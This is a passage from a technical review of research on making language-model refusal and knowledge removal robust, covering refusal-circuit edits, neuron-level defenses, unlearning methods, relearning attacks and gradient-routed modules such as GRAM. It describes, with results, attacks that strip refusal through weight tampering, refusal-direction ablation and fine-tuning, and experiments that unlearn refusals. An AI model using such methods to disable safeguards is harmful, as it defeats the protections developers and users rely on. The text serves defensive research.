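For crime, the mask prevented most of the over-refusal at a similar level of safety. It made much less difference in the other categories, and for sexual content the edit without a mask was more selective. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the advantage to the mask, but the control also trained through a LoRA adapter and made 25 passes through the data instead of 8.

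Editing the lowest-ranked components is a cleaner comparison because it used the same training settings as editing the circuit. In Llama, editing the circuit produced 20 percentage points more refusals of target requests on average than editing the lowest-ranked components. It also produced more refusals of harmless requests in four of the five categories, so a stronger edit of the lowest-ranked components might have closed part of the gap. In Gemma-3-4B, editing the lowest-ranked components came within 4 points of editing the circuit for hate and sexual content, and within 11 for crime. The choice of components seems to matter, but training can strengthen refusal through many of them. All of these results come from a single training run per setting.

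The edits worked least well for health requests, where refusal rates after editing ranged from 14% to 66%, and legal requests, where they ranged from 26% to 65%. Kasliwal and colleagues suggest that models draw less distinct boundaries in these areas. Another reason may be that some of the prompts seem harmless. One legal request that the model is supposed to refuse asks for three terms defining a court verdict, and one such health request asks for three words about feeling unwell. The original models probably had little tendency to refuse such requests, which left the edit little to strengthen.

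### Narrow in the weights, broad in behavior

If each edit had isolated refusal of one category, a model edited to refuse requests about crime should have refused legal questions about as often as before. Kasliwal and colleagues tested this with SORRY-Bench, a separate collection of unsafe requests. The table compares refusal rates after the crime edit with those after the edit designed for each category.

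| Requests tested | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama, crime edit | Llama, category's own edit | Gemma-3-4B, original | Gemma, crime edit | Gemma, category's own edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 76% | 95% | 86% | 65% | 93% | 84% |
| Health | 50% | 90% | 80% | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| Legal | 65% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 95% | 75% |
| Sexual | 68% | 98% | 98% | 70% | 90% | 98% |

The crime edit did at least as well as the edit made for the category being tested in seven of the eight comparisons. The health results come from only about ten prompts, but the pattern is consistent across categories. Although the crime edit changed less than 5% of the parameters, it affected refusal in general, not just refusal of crime prompts.

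The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for two categories shared about 73% of their components on average, compared with the 20% expected for two random selections of the same size. This fits the evidence from Joad and colleagues that different kinds of refusal rely on a common mechanism. The method may also have increased the overlap. It used the same refusals and agreeable openings for every category, so it could have found components that help to write any refusal, whatever the reason.

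Some of this spread is useful. On a test of disguised harmful requests, the original Llama model refused 32%, and the five edited versions refused 53% to 92%. But such an edit would not work for a company that wants its model to decline legal questions and otherwise behave as before.

It is also unclear how much the edits increase over-refusal. The main test's harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, such as a request for three adjectives that describe a day, so low refusal rates on them are weak evidence about whether the models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. General knowledge scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original in the two models the researchers tested most fully, but instruction following fell by 8.5 points in the Llama model edited to refuse sexual content.

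### Why concentration is a weakness

If a behavior depends on a few components, someone with access to the weights could remove it by changing them, and ordinary fine-tuning could remove it by accident. Wei and colleagues suggest that the small size of the safety-critical region may explain why fine-tuning weakens safety so easily. They propose making such regions harder to isolate, which would also make them harder for developers to inspect or edit.

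Redundancy could help a model keep its ability to refuse. Suppose the model can produce a refusal by any of m routes, and a change disables each route with probability q. If the routes fail independently, the model loses its ability to refuse with probability qᵐ. For q = 0.5, that is 50% with one route and about 6% with four. The benefit mostly disappears if all the routes pass through a shared component, because a single change can then disable them together.

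Two methods from August 2026 try to create this redundancy by training a model to refuse while its most important refusal neurons are switched off. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each neuron contributes to refusal and switch off the top 8,000 throughout training. They also switch off a random 15% of the others at each step, so that refusal does not come to depend on another small group. The training data include ordinary questions as well as harmful ones, to preserve general ability. After training, all the neurons are switched back on.

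The researchers then tested the models on 313 harmful requests, normally and under attacks that tamper with their internals. The table shows how many of these requests Qwen2.5-7B answered.

| Condition | Original model | After distributed training |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 14 | 0 |
| Strongest attack in the main test | 279 | 9 |
| Gradient-based attack, kept for a final test | 238 | 9 |
| Weight-pruning attack, kept for a final test | 87 | 4 |
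| Attack on the refusal direction, kept for a final test | 299 | 289 |

The method also protected against two attacks that Xie and colleagues had not used in designing it. It failed almost completely against the attack on the refusal direction, possibly because refusal came to depend on more neurons, but those neurons still acted through the same direction in the activations. Spreading refusal across more neurons would then not protect against an attack on that direction. The result differs between models. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the same attack succeeded on 133 requests before training and only 17 after.

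Spreading refusal over more neurons accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B without switching any neurons off, or with only one of the two kinds of switching, the strongest attack succeeded on 21 to 38 requests, down from 279. Refusal training therefore produced most of the drop, and using both kinds of switching lowered the number to 9.

The method updates about 75% of the model's parameters, so it does not keep the safety training local. Updating Qwen2.5-7B took about 15 minutes and 61 gigabytes of memory, and the method adds no overhead when the model runs. Scores on science questions and arithmetic rose slightly, perhaps because the training data included reasoning problems. Protection was much weaker in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that also accepts images. Given unsafe images, it answered 182 of 313 requests without any tampering and 231 under the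 strongest attack.

*NeuronGuard* uses a similar idea while a customer fine-tunes the model on a new task. Every 200 steps, the method trains simple classifiers to find the neurons that best distinguish harmful from harmless requests. It switches off the top 5% in each layer and trains the model to refuse without them. As other neurons take over, the method finds them in the next search and switches them off too.

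In a Llama model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, this defense reduced the success rate of an attack on safety neurons from 89% to 4%. Attacks that only changed the prompt succeeded at most 1% of the time, compared with 15% to 35% without the defense. With a fixed list of neurons instead of a repeated search, the attack on safety neurons succeeded 29% of the time, which suggests that the neurons most involved in refusal change during fine-tuning. This could help explain why freezing a fixed region protected safety so poorly in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

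The added safety made the models somewhat worse at the customer's task. Accuracy on film reviews fell only from 93% to 92% in Llama, but accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 65% to 58% in Qwen. *NeuronGuard* also includes a formal proof that the method lowers an upper bound on the attack's success rate. However, the proof counts an attack as successful if it exploits any one of the remaining safety neurons, whereas redundancy is useful when a model can lose some of them and still refuse. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

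Spreading refusal across more components would probably also make it harder to correct. A developer fixing one kind of over-refusal would have to change more components, and more of those would also support correct refusals.

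## Can knowledge be removed without harming what lies next to it?

Dangerous knowledge should be easier to isolate than refusal, because deleting it does not require the model to behave well in unfamiliar cases. But closely related knowledge is often useful. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of how to make a virus more contagious probably wants to keep the virology that vaccine researchers use, and the model may represent the two in similar ways.

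### What an unlearning method optimizes

Most unlearning methods fine-tune a model on a weighted sum of two losses, which Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, write as

L = α_f L_forget + α_r L_retain.

The forget term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain term falls as the model does better on the retain set or stays closer to its original state there. The two constants set how much weight each term gets.

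The simplest forget term is the log-probability of the forget text, log p. Minimizing it is called gradient ascent, because it raises the ordinary training loss. It tends to destroy far more than intended, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, trace this to the gradient of log p for a single word, which is (1/p)∇p. When p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the factor 1/p rises from 2 to 100. The method therefore pushes hardest on words the model has already forgotten, and it multiplies any small conflict with other knowledge by the same factor. Their remedy, weighted gradient ascent, gives each word a weight based on its current probability:

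L_forget = Σ p^α log p.

If the weight is held constant while computing the gradient, α = 1 cancels the factor 1/p completely, and smaller values of α cancel part of it.

Wang and colleagues tested plain gradient ascent and the weighted version on Llama 2 7B, estimating their effects with the gradient product from the first-order formula. Plain gradient ascent harmed performance on other data about as much as it affected the forget set, while the harm from the weighted version was considerably smaller.

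Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes activations instead of word probabilities. Let h(x) be the activations for text x at one chosen layer, h₀(x) the original model's activations there, u a fixed random direction and c a constant. The two terms, averaged over the text, are

L_forget = ‖h(x_forget) − c u‖²

L_retain = ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖².

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and used RMU to make models unlearn the biology and cybersecurity knowledge the questions test. RMU's forget term pushes the activations for all dangerous text toward one meaningless vector, which leaves little usable information for later layers. After unlearning, the models kept their scores in college biology and college computer science, but their scores in virology and computer security dropped sharply.

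RMU's retain set was general Wikipedia text, which doesn't show where dangerous virology ends and ordinary virology begins. The researchers had also collected ordinary biology and computing texts, but found that unlearning worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set. They reasoned that similar text would reteach the model some of the deleted knowledge. If so, the examples that would best protect neighboring subjects also help restore the knowledge that was removed.

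Unlearning can also change behavior unrelated to the removed knowledge. Dang and colleagues used a close variant of RMU to unlearn dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in Zephyr-7B, and replaced the random direction with one that represents positive sentiment. The model forgot roughly as much as it did with a random direction, but it labeled 45% of negative reviews as positive, compared with 17% with the random direction and 13% before unlearning. A developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed this, because the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of such knowledge, was only one point lower than with the random direction.

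### The price of forgetting

We can describe an unlearning run by how much it raises the loss on the forget set and on the retain set. Stronger settings usually raise both. If two runs each raise the forget loss by 0.4, but one raises the retain loss by 0.02 and the other by 0.05, the first is better. The trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, consists of the runs for which no other run raises the forget loss at least as much while raising the retain loss less. We can then compare two curves by how much the retain loss rises at the same level of forgetting.

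Even perfect removal would cause some loss in neighboring subjects, since a model trained without any text about dangerous viruses would be less accurate about viruses in general. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) separates this loss from avoidable damage by comparing unlearned image classifiers with classifiers retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. Several unlearning methods harmed performance on examples close to that data, which retraining would have preserved.

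### Six models with different degrees of entanglement

If shared structure causes this damage, unlearning should do less damage in a model that represents the two subjects more separately. Earlier tests varied the data or the unlearning algorithm, which makes the cause hard to identify. For instance, a forget set that shares more structure with the retain set inside a model may also share more facts with it, and those facts could cause the damage by themselves. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt kept the data and algorithms fixed and varied only the model.

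Six models, each with 254 million parameters, were trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an adjacent set, and the rest were the retain set. Selective Gradient Masking lets biology text update only a small reserved part of the model. To vary how separate biology knowledge was from other knowledge, this method was applied during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training.

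As this share increased, the final-layer activations for biology were further from those for the retain set on three measures of distance. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fall roughly into two groups.

The researchers then applied three methods to every model: weighted gradient ascent, RMU, and weight divergence regularization, which trains on the retain set while moving the weights as far as possible from their starting values. They tried four to six settings per method and ran each five times. They stopped a run when its biology loss slightly exceeded that of a model trained without biology, because any further increase would reflect general damage. The table compares the harm to other knowledge when the biology loss had risen by 0.4.

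| Method | Retain cost in the most entangled model, relative to the most separated models | Cost to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times | about 4 times |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear order |
| Weight divergence regularization | about 1.3 times | same order, but differences within the error |

Weighted gradient ascent gave the clearest result, and the models' curves form the same two groups as their activations. RMU's ratio compares very small amounts of damage, about a hundredth of those under weight divergence regularization, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as the more separated ones. Weight divergence regularization gave overlapping error ranges on the retain set too. Its loss doesn't use biology text, so its changes can't be targeted at biology, which may be why separation helped it least.

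None of the methods trained on the adjacent subjects to protect them, and these subjects were damaged more than the retain set. Separation still reduced the damage under weighted gradient ascent. This is encouraging for a developer who cannot list every neighboring subject in advance, although Selective Gradient Masking had also separated biology from the adjacent subjects, about two-thirds as much as from the retain set.

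Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. Selective Gradient Masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a small part of the model, so greater localization may explain some of the benefit. The models also started with different losses. Measuring each model against its own starting loss corrects for this, but not for other differences the training may have caused. The experiment is still the most direct evidence that a model's structure affects how much damage unlearning does, at least in small models.

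### Unlearning refusal in one domain

A developer may want a model to unlearn a refusal instead of a fact. A security company, for example, might want a model to answer questions about cyberattacks but stay cautious about everything else. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tried this with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*. They collected the models' own refusals of several hundred cybersecurity requests and, separately, of requests in a broader "safety" category. They then trained the models to make those refusals less likely, without showing them any harmful answers.

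Their method was negative preference optimization. Let r be the probability of a refusal under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model. The forget loss is

L_forget = (2/β) log(1 + r^β),

where β is a constant. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of log p multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 1, this multiplier is 1 at the start and about 0.02 once the refusal is a hundredth as likely, so the pressure fades as forgetting proceeds.

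The table shows Mistral's refusal rates from the 2025 preprint. For the last column, the researchers added a retain set containing some ordinary instructions and refusals from the other domains.

| Requests tested | Original model | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned, with retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% | 70% |
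| Safety | 94% | 64% | 37% | 41% |
| Bias | 97% | 95% | 40% | 57% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| Medical and legal | 46% | 40% | 17% | 26% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 10% | 18% |

The effects of unlearning cybersecurity refusals spread mainly to safety requests. The effects of unlearning safety refusals spread much further, and in Mistral, cybersecurity refusals fell more than safety refusals did. Qwen showed the same contrast. Unlearning cybersecurity refusals lowered its refusals of safety requests only from 98% to 91%, but unlearning safety refusals lowered its refusals of cybersecurity requests from 93% to 13%. General knowledge scores hardly changed in either model.

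Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusal. The insecure-code models gave malicious advice in response to harmless questions, which a model that refuses less does not necessarily do. The shared core of refusal could explain why the effect spread, without any change in the model's character. The safety requests also came from general collections of unsafe prompts, so their content may have overlapped with the other domains.

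The retain set fully restored Mistral's cybersecurity refusals but only some of its refusals about bias. In Qwen, cybersecurity refusals recovered to 55%. Ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers, combined with retain data, worked better in Mistral. Safety refusals fell to 28%, while refusals in the other domains stayed close to their original rates or rose above them, and general knowledge scores dropped by three points. In both approaches, the retain data came from the domains the researchers wanted to restore, so these results don't show that refusals would survive in a domain nobody thought to include.

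Entanglement between domains in the original model may help predict where damage spreads. At an early layer of Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to the activations for safety requests, while the safety direction overlapped broadly with every other domain. This matches the pattern of damage, but two interventions are too few to establish a rule.

### Which facts survive

Unlearning also affects facts within the forget set unevenly. Shah and colleagues asked four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters 300 questions about Harry Potter and 300 about U.S. senators, putting each question in four ways. They gave a question a higher connection score the more entities it named and the closer those entities were to the central figures in the network of names. They linked the loss of well-connected facts to catastrophic interference.

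Before unlearning, the average correlation between connection and recall was between 0.39 and 0.51. One unlearning method, WHP, trains a model to continue prompts about the forgotten subject with generic text. It weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Another method, GA+KL, combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on the retain set. It reversed the correlation, to between −0.14 and −0.25, in all eight combinations of model and subject.

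Shah and colleagues propose that WHP hides a fact but leaves the links to it intact, so the model can still reveal a well-connected fact. They suggest that gradient ascent instead causes interference by damaging the parameters that connected facts share.

They tested this by rewriting questions to name more or fewer entities without changing what was asked. Adding names to weakly connected questions raised recall from 11% to 69% after WHP, but lowered it from 13% to 4% after GA+KL. Removing names from well-connected questions lowered recall after WHP and raised it after GA+KL. These results show that wording affects recall, but not that shared parameters are the reason. Extra names may give hints, which would help after WHP. They also make a question look more like the forget set, which could trigger more suppression after gradient ascent.

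Some results also conflict with the reversal. Before the rewriting, GA+KL models answered 37% of the well-connected questions in this test and 13% of the weakly connected ones. Presenting the user as an authority gave questions the highest connection scores of the four framings, yet it raised recall after GA+KL by 5 to 17 points.

### Removed, or only suppressed?

A model that fails to answer a question may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but be prevented from expressing it. Rewording the question can reveal some suppressed knowledge. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested unlearned models on paraphrases that had not appeared in training. Of the models trained with loss-based methods, including gradient ascent, 77% to 87% still showed signs of the facts they were supposed to forget. Methods that edited weights directly made models forget the facts across phrasings,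 but damaged knowledge the models were supposed to keep. Forgetting has to generalize beyond the training examples to be useful, but it can then also affect knowledge that should stay.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a stricter definition of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been the other year, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols, if Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning process, then

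I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use retraining as a test. They take facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and make the model unlearn them all. They then retrain it on 80% of the facts and test it on the other 20%. Since the retraining facts contain no information about the test facts, any large recovery on the test facts must come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

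For facts learned in pre-training, retraining restored accuracy to at least 88% of the level the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers, at settings that preserved most performance on retained knowledge. When Deeb and Roger increased RMU's strength until accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, retraining still recovered much of the forgotten knowledge. Unlearning can therefore severely damage other knowledge without removing the target.

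A low recovery rate is weaker evidence, because each fact could be hidden in a different way, and retraining on some would then not expose the others. The recovery rate also depends on the source of the facts. Two of the three methods had rates below 35% on invented birthdays learned in fine-tuning, so tests on such facts may make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

Another retraining test measures how quickly a model relearns the removed knowledge, compared with a model that never had it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. When they taught Korean to both models, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, which showed that matching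 the outputs had not removed its knowledge of Korean.

A new, randomly initialized model trained on the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest unlearning first and then training a new or partly randomized model to imitate the result. In their small-scale tests, the strongest partly randomized version matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute. Because this repair takes so much compute, building the separation in during training looks more competitive.

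Newer methods can make unlearning last longer without rebuilding the model. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning mostly changes activations along the few axes where they vary most. Many kinds of text share these axes, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along them. To avoid the shared axes, they combined an existing method, CIR, which removes them from each gradient, with their own, MCU, which removes them from the activations before calculating the forget loss.

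The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on cybersecurity questions, using Deeb and Roger's retraining test. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the MLP blocks away from their original directions. Guessing would give about 25% accuracy.

| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Cybersecurity after unlearning | Cybersecurity after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | |
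| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU with both | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Adding MCU alone to RMU made little difference, but adding MCU and CIR together made relearning much harder. CIR also prevented most of the loss of general knowledge, as we would expect if changes along shared axes cause collateral damage. The best combination kept cybersecurity accuracy within seven points of guessing after retraining, with almost no loss of general knowledge. However, an overall MMLU score can hide a large loss in one subject, such as the drops in virology and computer security under RMU, so we can't tell from these results how much legitimate computer security knowledge the model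 lost.

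## Can training reserve separate parts of a model for separate knowledge?

Unlearning has to remove knowledge from wherever a finished model stores it, but a developer who controls pre-training can choose the location in advance. If training on text about dangerous viruses updates only a reserved group of weights, deleting that group should remove what the model learned from that text. The remaining weights must still work well without it and must not contain the same knowledge from other text.

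### Gradient routing as an algorithm

The method that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024 does this by controlling which weights each training example can change. Their procedure for removing knowledge has four steps:

1. Add extra neurons to some of the model's layers, and label the training examples that belong to the forget set.
2. Run every example through the whole model and compute the loss as usual.
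3. If the example is labeled, apply a mask that reduces, blocks or even reverses updates to the original neurons in those layers, so that mainly the new neurons learn from it. If it is not labeled, update everything.
4. After training, delete the new neurons and train briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

In simplified form, training on example x changes parameter j by −η m_j(x) g_j(x), where g_j(x) is the ordinary gradient and m_j(x) is the mask. A mask of 1 leaves the update unchanged, and a mask of 0 blocks it.

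Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million parameters that learned from simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, a tree or woodland, about 20% of the data. They compared gradient routing with data filtering, or training a new model without the forget set. When every forget story had a label, filtering resisted retraining best. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. Nardo (2025) reports in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* that, with half the labels, the loss on forget stories rose by about 0.5 under gradient routing and 0.3 under filtering. However, the model became worse at the other stories as the researchers routed more data.

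The result was less clear in a larger test, which used a model with 700 million parameters. The researchers routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to a small block of neurons. Deleting the block raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the immediate damage was not specific to virology. The damage was greater on virology text only after the researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and then retrained it on two virology examples. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on web text.

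### Why unlabeled examples come to rely on the reserved part

Filtering has no effect on forget examples that nobody labeled, because the model trains on them like any other text. Gradient routing also trains on them without a mask, but Cloud and colleagues attribute its advantage over filtering to an effect they call absorption. Once the reserved part of the model has learned something from labeled examples, it also helps predict similar unlabeled ones. The model then makes smaller errors on those examples, so the other weights have less to learn from them.

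Suppose a model's prediction is s + m, where s comes from the shared weights and m from the reserved part. The correct value is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − s − m)². The gradient for s is −(1 − s − m), so if labeled examples have already raised m to 0.9 while s is still 0, the gradient has a size of 0.1 instead of 1. Unlabeled examples update s and m equally, so each gains 0.05 before the loss reaches zero. Deleting the reserved part leaves a prediction of 0.05. A filtered model has no reserved part, so the same unlabeled examples would raise s to 1.

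Real models show signs of absorption. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single axis of a model's activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that axis also included "Oregon," "Texas" and "Sacramento." In the virology test, the loss stayed 0.17 above its original level even when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation. Absorption requires the reserved part to be active when the model processes unlabeled text. An earlier design called DEMix, which runs only one specialized module at a time, did not show absorption.

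### Masking the forward pass as well

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) develops Selective Gradient Masking, the method used to make the six models with different degrees of entanglement. The method reserves 64 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, and treats text in three ways.

| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as forget | Whole model | Reserved weights only |
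| Labeled as retain | Reserved weights set to zero | Shared weights only |
| Unlabeled | Whole model | All weights |

Setting the reserved weights to zero on some of the retain text trains the model to work without them, which should make deleting them later less damaging. Selective Gradient Masking also changes the backward pass. On forget text, it computes all the gradients normally and then sets those of the shared weights to zero. The 2024 version masked gradients as they passed through activations, which changed the updates to earlier layers and still let forget text alter some of the shared weights.

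The researchers first trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked into the shared weights. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But loss on English was somewhat higher than with filtering.

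Gradient measurements partly support absorption as the reason so little Spanish leaked. Unlabeled Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did. But the shared weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size alone does not explain the low leakage.

A second experiment used English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. An automatic classifier labeled the articles, but such labels are imperfect because an article about medicine can contain plenty of biology. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their model was worse at biology than both filtered models. It needed about 5% more training compute than an ordinary model to reach the same loss on general subjects.

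They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed 50 steps. The weakly filtered model needed 325, and the strictly filtered model and the one trained with Selective Gradient Masking both needed 350. A little of the Selective Gradient Masking model's resistance may come from it being slightly worse in general. The researchers also compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match its general loss, and the two relearned biology at a similar rate in the later stages. Both still resisted relearning much more than the RMU model.

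### GRAM: one module for each subject

Deleting knowledge also takes it away from people with a good reason to use it. A biosecurity lab may need a model that knows virology, while the public version should not have that knowledge. A developer could train a separate model on filtered data for each group of users, but this would be very expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that aims to produce all these versions in a single training run. They developed it at the company AE Studio with Anthropic.

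GRAM adds a small group of neurons for each restricted subject to every MLP block. If h is the input to a block, E₀ the ordinary neurons and E_i the module for subject i, the output is

E₀(h) + Σ m_i E_i(h),

where m_i is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the ordinary neurons and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The module always learns from the text, and the shared weights learn from it only some of the time. On general text, the trainer sometimes switches on a random module too, so that general ability depends less on which modules are active.

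The researchers measure performance with a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. Let L_i(s) be the ordinary model's loss on subject i after s training steps. If ℓ is the tested model's loss on that subject and ℓ₀ is the ordinary model's final loss, then

compute ratio = L_i⁻¹(ℓ) / L_i⁻¹(ℓ₀).

If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and reached the tested model's loss after 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. The ratio should be about 1 for subjects that a model keeps and much lower for removed subjects. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a ratio of 0.6 does not mean that the model has lost 40% of its knowledge. If loss fell in proportion to s^(−0.1), for example, where s is the number of training steps, the tested model's loss would be only about 5% higher than the ordinary model's final loss.

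#### Story topics

The first test used a 26-million-parameter model and two million children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, had their own modules. The table compares GRAM with three alternatives. LoRA trains a model on the general stories, then adds a separate adapter for each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible.

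| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering on every measure, while retraining restored nearly everything that MaxEnt had removed. The removed topics still score 0.77 because stories about aliens share most of their vocabulary and grammar with other stories. The change is clearer in the stories the models write. When GRAM continued a story that began with a strange whirring sound outside a boy's home, it introduced a small alien with the module on, but had the boy see tiny robots working in the fields with the module off. The separation persisted when Roland and colleagues increased the number of topics with modules from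 4 to 20, although the removed topics scored somewhat higher.

#### Dual-use subjects

The second test used an 800-million-parameter model trained on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Four more subjects had modules: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for specialized software. Each subject made up about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the training data.

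GRAM and LoRA performed almost as data filtering did on the general text, the kept subjects and the removed subjects. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, whereas GRAM needed one. To test whether the removal would last, the researchers retrained each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM, LoRA and filtering all resisted this well, but the retraining mostly reversed MaxEnt's removal. In example sentences, switching off a GRAM module raised the loss mainly on specialist words, such as "fission" and "latency", and hardly affected ordinary ones.

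Since GRAM and LoRA scored about equally in the main test, the case for GRAM's more complicated training depends on two other experiments. In the first, the researchers switched on all four modules together, a combination the model had never trained with. The model's virology score was the same as with the virology module alone. When they combined the four LoRA adapters, performance fell on every subject. Four modules that combine freely can give 16 versions of the model, and filtering would require a separate training run for each.

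In the second experiment, Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabeled text as general text, while GRAM processed it with every module on and updated all the weights. After deletion, scores on the removed subjects were 0.60 under GRAM and 0.85 under both filtering and LoRA. Scores on general text were 0.96 under GRAM and 0.99 under filtering. The researchers attribute GRAM's advantage in removing the subjects to absorption, but they did not test that mechanism directly.

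The labels in that experiment were missing at random. A real classifier would probably make systematic mistakes, such as missing virology papers that avoid the usual terms. The module might then learn too little from the labeled papers about the content of the missed ones for absorption to work. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a question for future research.

#### Larger models

The researchers also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more data for the larger ones. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. The compute ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew, both before and after retraining. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while larger models gain more from specialized material.

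This trend is encouraging, but it measures removal relative to an ordinary model of the same size. The larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The risk of misuse depends on a model's absolute ability, and these results don't show that deletion keeps that ability below any fixed level. The retraining test also used the same amount of text at every size, so the attack became weaker relative to the original training as the models grew.

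The two largest sizes had only one training run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on the subject it kept jumped above the trend, probably because the researchers had changed how they combined gradients from different kinds of text. This strengthened the module's training, and they had not reduced the amount of specialized data to compensate.

### Does useful knowledge go with the module?

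In these experiments, Selective Gradient Masking reduced general performance only slightly, as did GRAM at every size. However, both were evaluated on next-word prediction, which can fail to reveal losses on practical tasks.

Removing the module for a restricted subject also removes useful knowledge of that subject. The virology module contains both harmless and dangerous virology because the labels mark all virology papers, not only the dangerous ones. GRAM deals with this by giving trusted users the whole module, but it does not separate the two kinds of knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

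The evidence on neighboring subjects is thinner. Roland and colleagues did not report separate scores for subjects such as immunology, and because web text made up 83% of their training data, the overall average could easily hide a decline in one small field. Shilov and colleagues measured medicine, chemistry and the environment, which are close to biology. After deletion, their model's loss on these subjects was higher than the weakly filtered model's but lower than the strictly filtered model's, so it had kept some knowledge that the strict filter removed. Some decline was to be expected, since even the weak filter made the model worse at these subjects than ordinary training did.

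Roland and colleagues also measured what a model loses when its shared weights are kept from learning a restricted subject. In the story model, they varied how often text on the four special topics could update those weights.

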